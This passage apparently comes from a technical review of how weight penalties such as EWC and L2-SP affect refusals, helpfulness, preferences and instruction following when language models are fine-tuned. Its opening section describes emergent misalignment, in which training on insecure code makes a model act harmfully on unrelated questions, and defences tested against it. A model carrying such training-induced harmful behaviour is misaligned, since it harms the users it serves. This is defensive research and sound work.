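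Loss of refusals isn't the only way fine-tuning can damage an aligned model. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, makes the model behave harmfully on unrelated questions. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested five ways to prevent this during training:

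- a KL penalty toward the original model on the training data
- a penalty on changes to hidden states
- steering the model toward an "evil" direction in its activations during training, so that the weights don't have to learn it
- a system prompt that tells the model to be malicious during training
- mixing in ordinary instruction data

None of these is a weight penalty, so the study doesn't show whether L2-SP or EWC would help. The KL penalty was effective against emergent misalignment, but the model trained with it did poorly on a synthetic arithmetic task that required behavior very different from the original model's. The best overall results came from mixing in ordinary examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did.

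Kaczér and colleagues (2026) cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that a model can become broadly misaligned with a smaller weight change than it needs to become misaligned only in the narrow domain. L2-SP penalizes the smaller change less, so when both solutions fit the new data equally well, it could steer training toward broad misalignment unless it is strong enough to prevent both. EWC could have the opposite effect, but only if its Fisher values penalize the broad change more. Estimating those values from harmful requests and refusals alone may not be enough, because emergent misalignment also shows up in answers to everyday questions.

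## What the penalties do for helpfulness and general ability

A model can keep its refusals and still become less useful. It may lose skills such as arithmetic, write answers that people like less, or stop following instructions about length and format. These losses can occur separately, so a penalty that prevents one may not prevent the others. EWC can also reduce helpfulness directly. It kept Alssum and colleagues' model from learning to code, and it could increase over-refusal.

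### Gemma 2 learns Lithuanian

In *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025) tried to improve a chat model's Lithuanian without damaging its other abilities. They trained all the weights of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters to predict Lithuanian web text. For the EWC penalty, they computed an empirical Fisher from English MMLU questions. They trained six versions, with λ set to 0, 10², 10³, 10⁶, 10⁹ and 10¹², and tested each on seven benchmarks in English and Lithuanian. The benchmarks covered science, reading, math, common sense, general knowledge and truthfulness.

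Without the penalty, average accuracy fell sharply, often below the original model's level. With EWC, the model kept its English ability on all seven benchmarks. Its Lithuanian scores improved on five of them, but not on reading comprehension or truthfulness.

Math needed a stronger penalty than the other skills. The Lithuanian text contained no mathematics, and the model kept its ability to solve grade-school problems only when λ was above about 10⁶. Above about 10¹¹, the model barely changed. Both thresholds are rough because Šliogeris and colleagues tested only one value between 10⁶ and 10¹², which was 10⁹. It was the only value they tested that preserved math and still let the model learn.

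EWC's benefit for Lithuanian is surprising, since a penalty on change should normally make a new language harder to learn. Training without the penalty was probably damaging the model. Šliogeris and colleagues suggest that the web text was too limited to improve a model trained on much larger and more varied data. The learning rate, 0.0002, was also high for training all of a language model's weights. A lower learning rate without a penalty might have preserved many of the same skills, but they didn't test this.

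The study tested no other method of preventing forgetting, so the results don't show whether the Fisher values mattered or whether any strong pull toward the starting weights would have worked. The MMLU score is weak evidence because the Fisher values came from the same benchmark, though the other six tests don't have this problem. The study covers one small model, and none of its tests measured conversation or refusals.

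### Old facts and general knowledge

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) compares L2-SP and EWC more directly. The researchers trained a language model on new facts and measured how well it still answered questions about facts it had already learned. They tried several strengths for each penalty. Because the pretraining data was unavailable, they estimated EWC's Fisher values from facts the model had already learned.

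| Training | Old facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| L2-SP, best strength | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC, best strength | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| EWC, λ = 10⁵ | 86.9% | 44.4% |

Accuracy on the old facts had peaked at about 93%. L2-SP prevented about a fifth of the loss from that peak, and EWC just under a third, without slowing new learning. Raising λ to 10⁵ preserved more of the old facts, but the model then learned less than half of the new ones. LoRA at rank 64, with no penalty, did about as well as EWC, keeping 83.4% of the old facts correct and learning about 95% of the new ones.

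EWC did better in *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, which includes it as a baseline for training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 4 billion tokens of medical text. Average accuracy on five general tests fell from 62.4% to 58.9% with randomly chosen text and no penalty, but only to 61.0% with EWC, so the penalty prevented about 60% of the loss.

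EWC reduced medical learning only slightly, though the paper describes the reduction as severe. Perplexity on medical text fell from 9.5 to 7.6 without the penalty and to 7.8 with it, so EWC kept about 90% of the improvement. Accuracy on the two sets of medical questions was 0.2 and 1.0 points lower with EWC, well within the margins of error. Replaying general text reduced forgetting further, to a loss of 0.9 points, but medical perplexity then fell only to 8.3.

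### Learning one set of preferences after another

General skills are only part of helpfulness, since a model can answer exam questions correctly and still write replies that people dislike. *COPR* (2024), an early study of continual preference learning, tested both penalties while fine-tuning Llama-7B on the answers people preferred in three successive tasks: helpful and harmless dialogue, summaries of Reddit posts, and positive endings for film reviews.

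The equal penalty pulled the model toward its weights at the end of the previous task, so the anchor changed with each new task. Automatic preference models or classifiers scored the answers from 0 to 1. Forgetting is the average drop in score on the first two tasks, from the end of training on each task to the end of the whole sequence.

| Training | Dialogue | Summaries | Film reviews | Forgetting |
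|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.772 | 0.771 | 0.580 | 0.043 |
| Equal penalty | 0.780 | 0.764 | 0.640 | 0.024 |
| EWC | 0.792 | 0.771 | 0.645 | 0.013 |
| Replay with stored logits | 0.817 | 0.774 | 0.637 | 0.018 |
| All tasks together | 0.825 | 0.781 | 0.641 | – |

EWC cut forgetting by 0.030, but it raised the final scores on the two earlier tasks by only 0.010 on average. The remaining 0.020 must come from lower scores just after training on those tasks, which left less room for the scores to fall later. The equal penalty left the average final score on the earlier tasks almost the same as with no penalty, so nearly all of its apparent reduction in forgetting came from these lower starting scores. Forgetting scores should therefore always be reported with the final scores.

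Some of the table's numbers are also doubtful. The three scores without a penalty average 0.708, but *COPR* gives their average as 0.720. The standard deviations for the equal penalty and EWC are identical to four decimal places in five columns, which suggests a copying error. EWC's gain of 0.020 on dialogue may be real, but it is small and less than half of replay's.

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) measured how a model's preferences change when it learns conflicting ones through direct preference optimization, though it didn't test a weight penalty. When the model was trained for harmless answers and then for helpful ones, the margin by which it favored the harmless answers fell from 0.925 to 0.707. Direct preference optimization limits how far the model's probabilities move from those of a reference model, so some loss occurred even with an anchor on the outputs.

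In the same experiment, the model favored the more helpful answer in only 38.1% of pairs after the harmlessness stage. Helpfulness training raised this to 57.8%. A strong penalty for moving away from the harmlessness checkpoint would have preserved the model's harmlessness, but also its preference for less helpful answers. A developer who wants both harmlessness and helpfulness should anchor to a checkpoint that has finished both stages.

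### Protecting skills during preference training

Earlier work used L2-SP to protect general skills from alignment training. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studied the alignment tax, the loss of general skills during reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its anchor was OpenLLaMA-3B after instruction tuning but before preference training, so L2-SP pulled the model away from the answers people preferred. With a finished aligned checkpoint as the anchor, the same penalty would protect both the preferences and the general skills.

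For preference training, Lin and colleagues had the model write 32 answers to each prompt and trained it on the one that a reward model scored highest. They tried L2-SP strengths from 0.01 to 0.1. The penalty reduced the loss of ability in reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and translation, but it also lowered the reward. They didn't test EWC.

Averaging the weights from before and after preference training gave a better trade-off than nearly every alternative, including L2-SP, LoRA and early stopping. This is unexpected because, in the quadratic model, L2-SP should keep more of the new learning than averaging does. It may be because the five penalty strengths covered only a tenfold range. Lin and colleagues suggest that averaging does well because the models from before and after training rely on partly different features, which makes their average less likely to fail than either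 one alone.

The effect of averaging also varied by layer. When Lin and colleagues averaged only the first third of the layers, both the reward and the general skills improved. They then chose a separate averaging ratio for each third. On Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model based on Mistral, this raised the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to a reference model's from 8.1% to 9.3%, and the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9. A weight penalty could likewise be stronger on the early layers. EWC does this only if their Fisher values are larger, and L2-SP would need a separate strength for each group of layers.

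### Following instructions

IFEval measures whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required length or format. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) reports IFEval scores for chat models trained to translate with EWC. The Fisher values came mainly from Tülu, a public collection of instructions and answers. EWC-DR is Liu and Chang's version of EWC with reversed logits. The general average covers eight tests, including IFEval.

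| Model | Training | IFEval | Grade-school math | TruthfulQA | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | Before fine-tuning | 54.3 | 44.7 | 39.0 | 44.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | EWC, λ = 1,000 | 55.1 | 39.4 | 44.2 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | EWC-DR, λ = 10,000 | 52.5 | 41.8 | 45.8 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Before fine-tuning | 78.7 | 83.2 | 55.0 | 66.8 |
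| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | EWC, λ = 1,000 | 69.7 | 77.7 | 46.5 | 63.1 |

With EWC, the smaller model followed instructions as well as before. Its general average fell by only 0.9 points, but its math score fell by 5.3 and its truthfulness score rose by 5.2. With EWC-DR, math fell slightly less and instruction following fell slightly more, so EWC-DR was not clearly better than EWC here, although it had been better on image classifiers.

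The larger model lost 9 points on IFEval and 3.7 on the general average. A rival method scored much lower, with 52.9 on IFEval and 53.0 overall, so EWC may still have prevented considerable damage. It is unclear why the larger model lost more. A fixed λ could protect a larger model less if the gradient is spread over more weights, making each weight's Fisher value smaller. The Fisher data also differed, with 10,000 Tülu examples for the small model and 800 for the large one, plus 1,600 examples of translation instructions.

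IFEval tests general instructions, but a translation model also has to follow instructions about the translation itself. According to the subtitle of *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, methods that reduce general forgetting do not preserve this narrower ability. A model with a good IFEval score may therefore still fail to follow the instructions its users care about.

*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) found larger score drops with a baseline called "L2 Reg". After fine-tuning on science questions, two models lost 23.9 and 20.6 points on IFEval but only 1.3 and 3.6 on MMLU, so testing only MMLU would have missed most of the damage. If "L2 Reg" means L2-SP, this is strong evidence that the tested strength was too weak to preserve instruction following, but the result has little bearing on L2-SP if the term means ordinary weight decay.

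Shorter answers may explain part of the IFEval losses. In one run without a penalty, the average length of Qwen3-4B's answers on the test fell from 1,721 characters to 572. A model that has learned to answer briefly will often fail an instruction to write several paragraphs, even if it can still interpret the instruction correctly.

EWC could easily miss a change in reply length if its Fisher values come from multiple-choice questions, whose answers are only a letter or a few words long. Estimating them from full-length replies would cover the choice to stop or continue at each token. Even then, the Fisher values for that choice may be very small, as they are for confident refusals, because the model usually gives continuing a probability close to 1 in the middle of an answer.

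The only MT-Bench result for a weight penalty seems to come from Kim and colleagues' test, where the score dropped, but the penalty strength may have been badly chosen.

### An EWC baseline that changes almost nothing

EWC looks useless for language models in some recent papers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning*, trained four models on eight tasks in sequence, including classification, summarization, coding and math. They tested general math ability on GSM8K, whose grade-school problems were not in the training data. The table averages their results over three task orders. New-task scores are averages over all eight tasks at the end of training.

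| Model | GSM8K: plain, all weights | EWC | LoRA | New tasks: plain, all weights | EWC | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.4% | 4.0% | 34.1% | 29.7 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.4% | 1.7% | 21.0% | 17.3 | 18.4 | 44.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 4.2% | 3.9% | 44.6% | 34.3 | 38.1 | 51.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 21.6% | 21.5% | 70.9% | 48.3 | 47.8 | 47.8 |

EWC preserved practically no more math ability than plain training, while LoRA preserved far more in all four models. EWC did improve the average score on the new tasks for three of them.

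The EWC baseline used λ = 0.5 for every model and task order, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues don't report searching for a better value. Penalty strengths aren't directly comparable between papers, but a rough calculation suggests that 0.5 is far too weak. If one example's gradient has length 1, as in the earlier memory estimate, a typical Fisher value in a model with 8 billion weights is around 10⁻¹⁰. For a weight that has moved by 0.001, the penalty's gradient is then about 90 million times smaller than the gradient of the new loss.

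The two would balance at a λ of about 45 million, which is within the range where Gemma 2 began to keep its math ability (10⁶ to 10⁹). But the estimate depends heavily on the scale of the Fisher values, and in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, a λ of 10⁵ already blocked much of the new learning.

A larger λ might not have preserved general ability, because the penalty probably protected the earlier tasks in the sequence instead. Wang, Zhang and colleagues treat the pretraining data as unavailable and describe EWC as protecting weights that matter to previous tasks. The anchor also moves to the latest weights after each task. If the Fisher values came only from the earlier tasks, they contained no direct information about general math or coding. Replay also stored examples only from those tasks. Its GSM8K score on Llama 3 was also below 4% in every task order.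 The translation experiments avoided this problem by estimating the Fisher values from general instructions.
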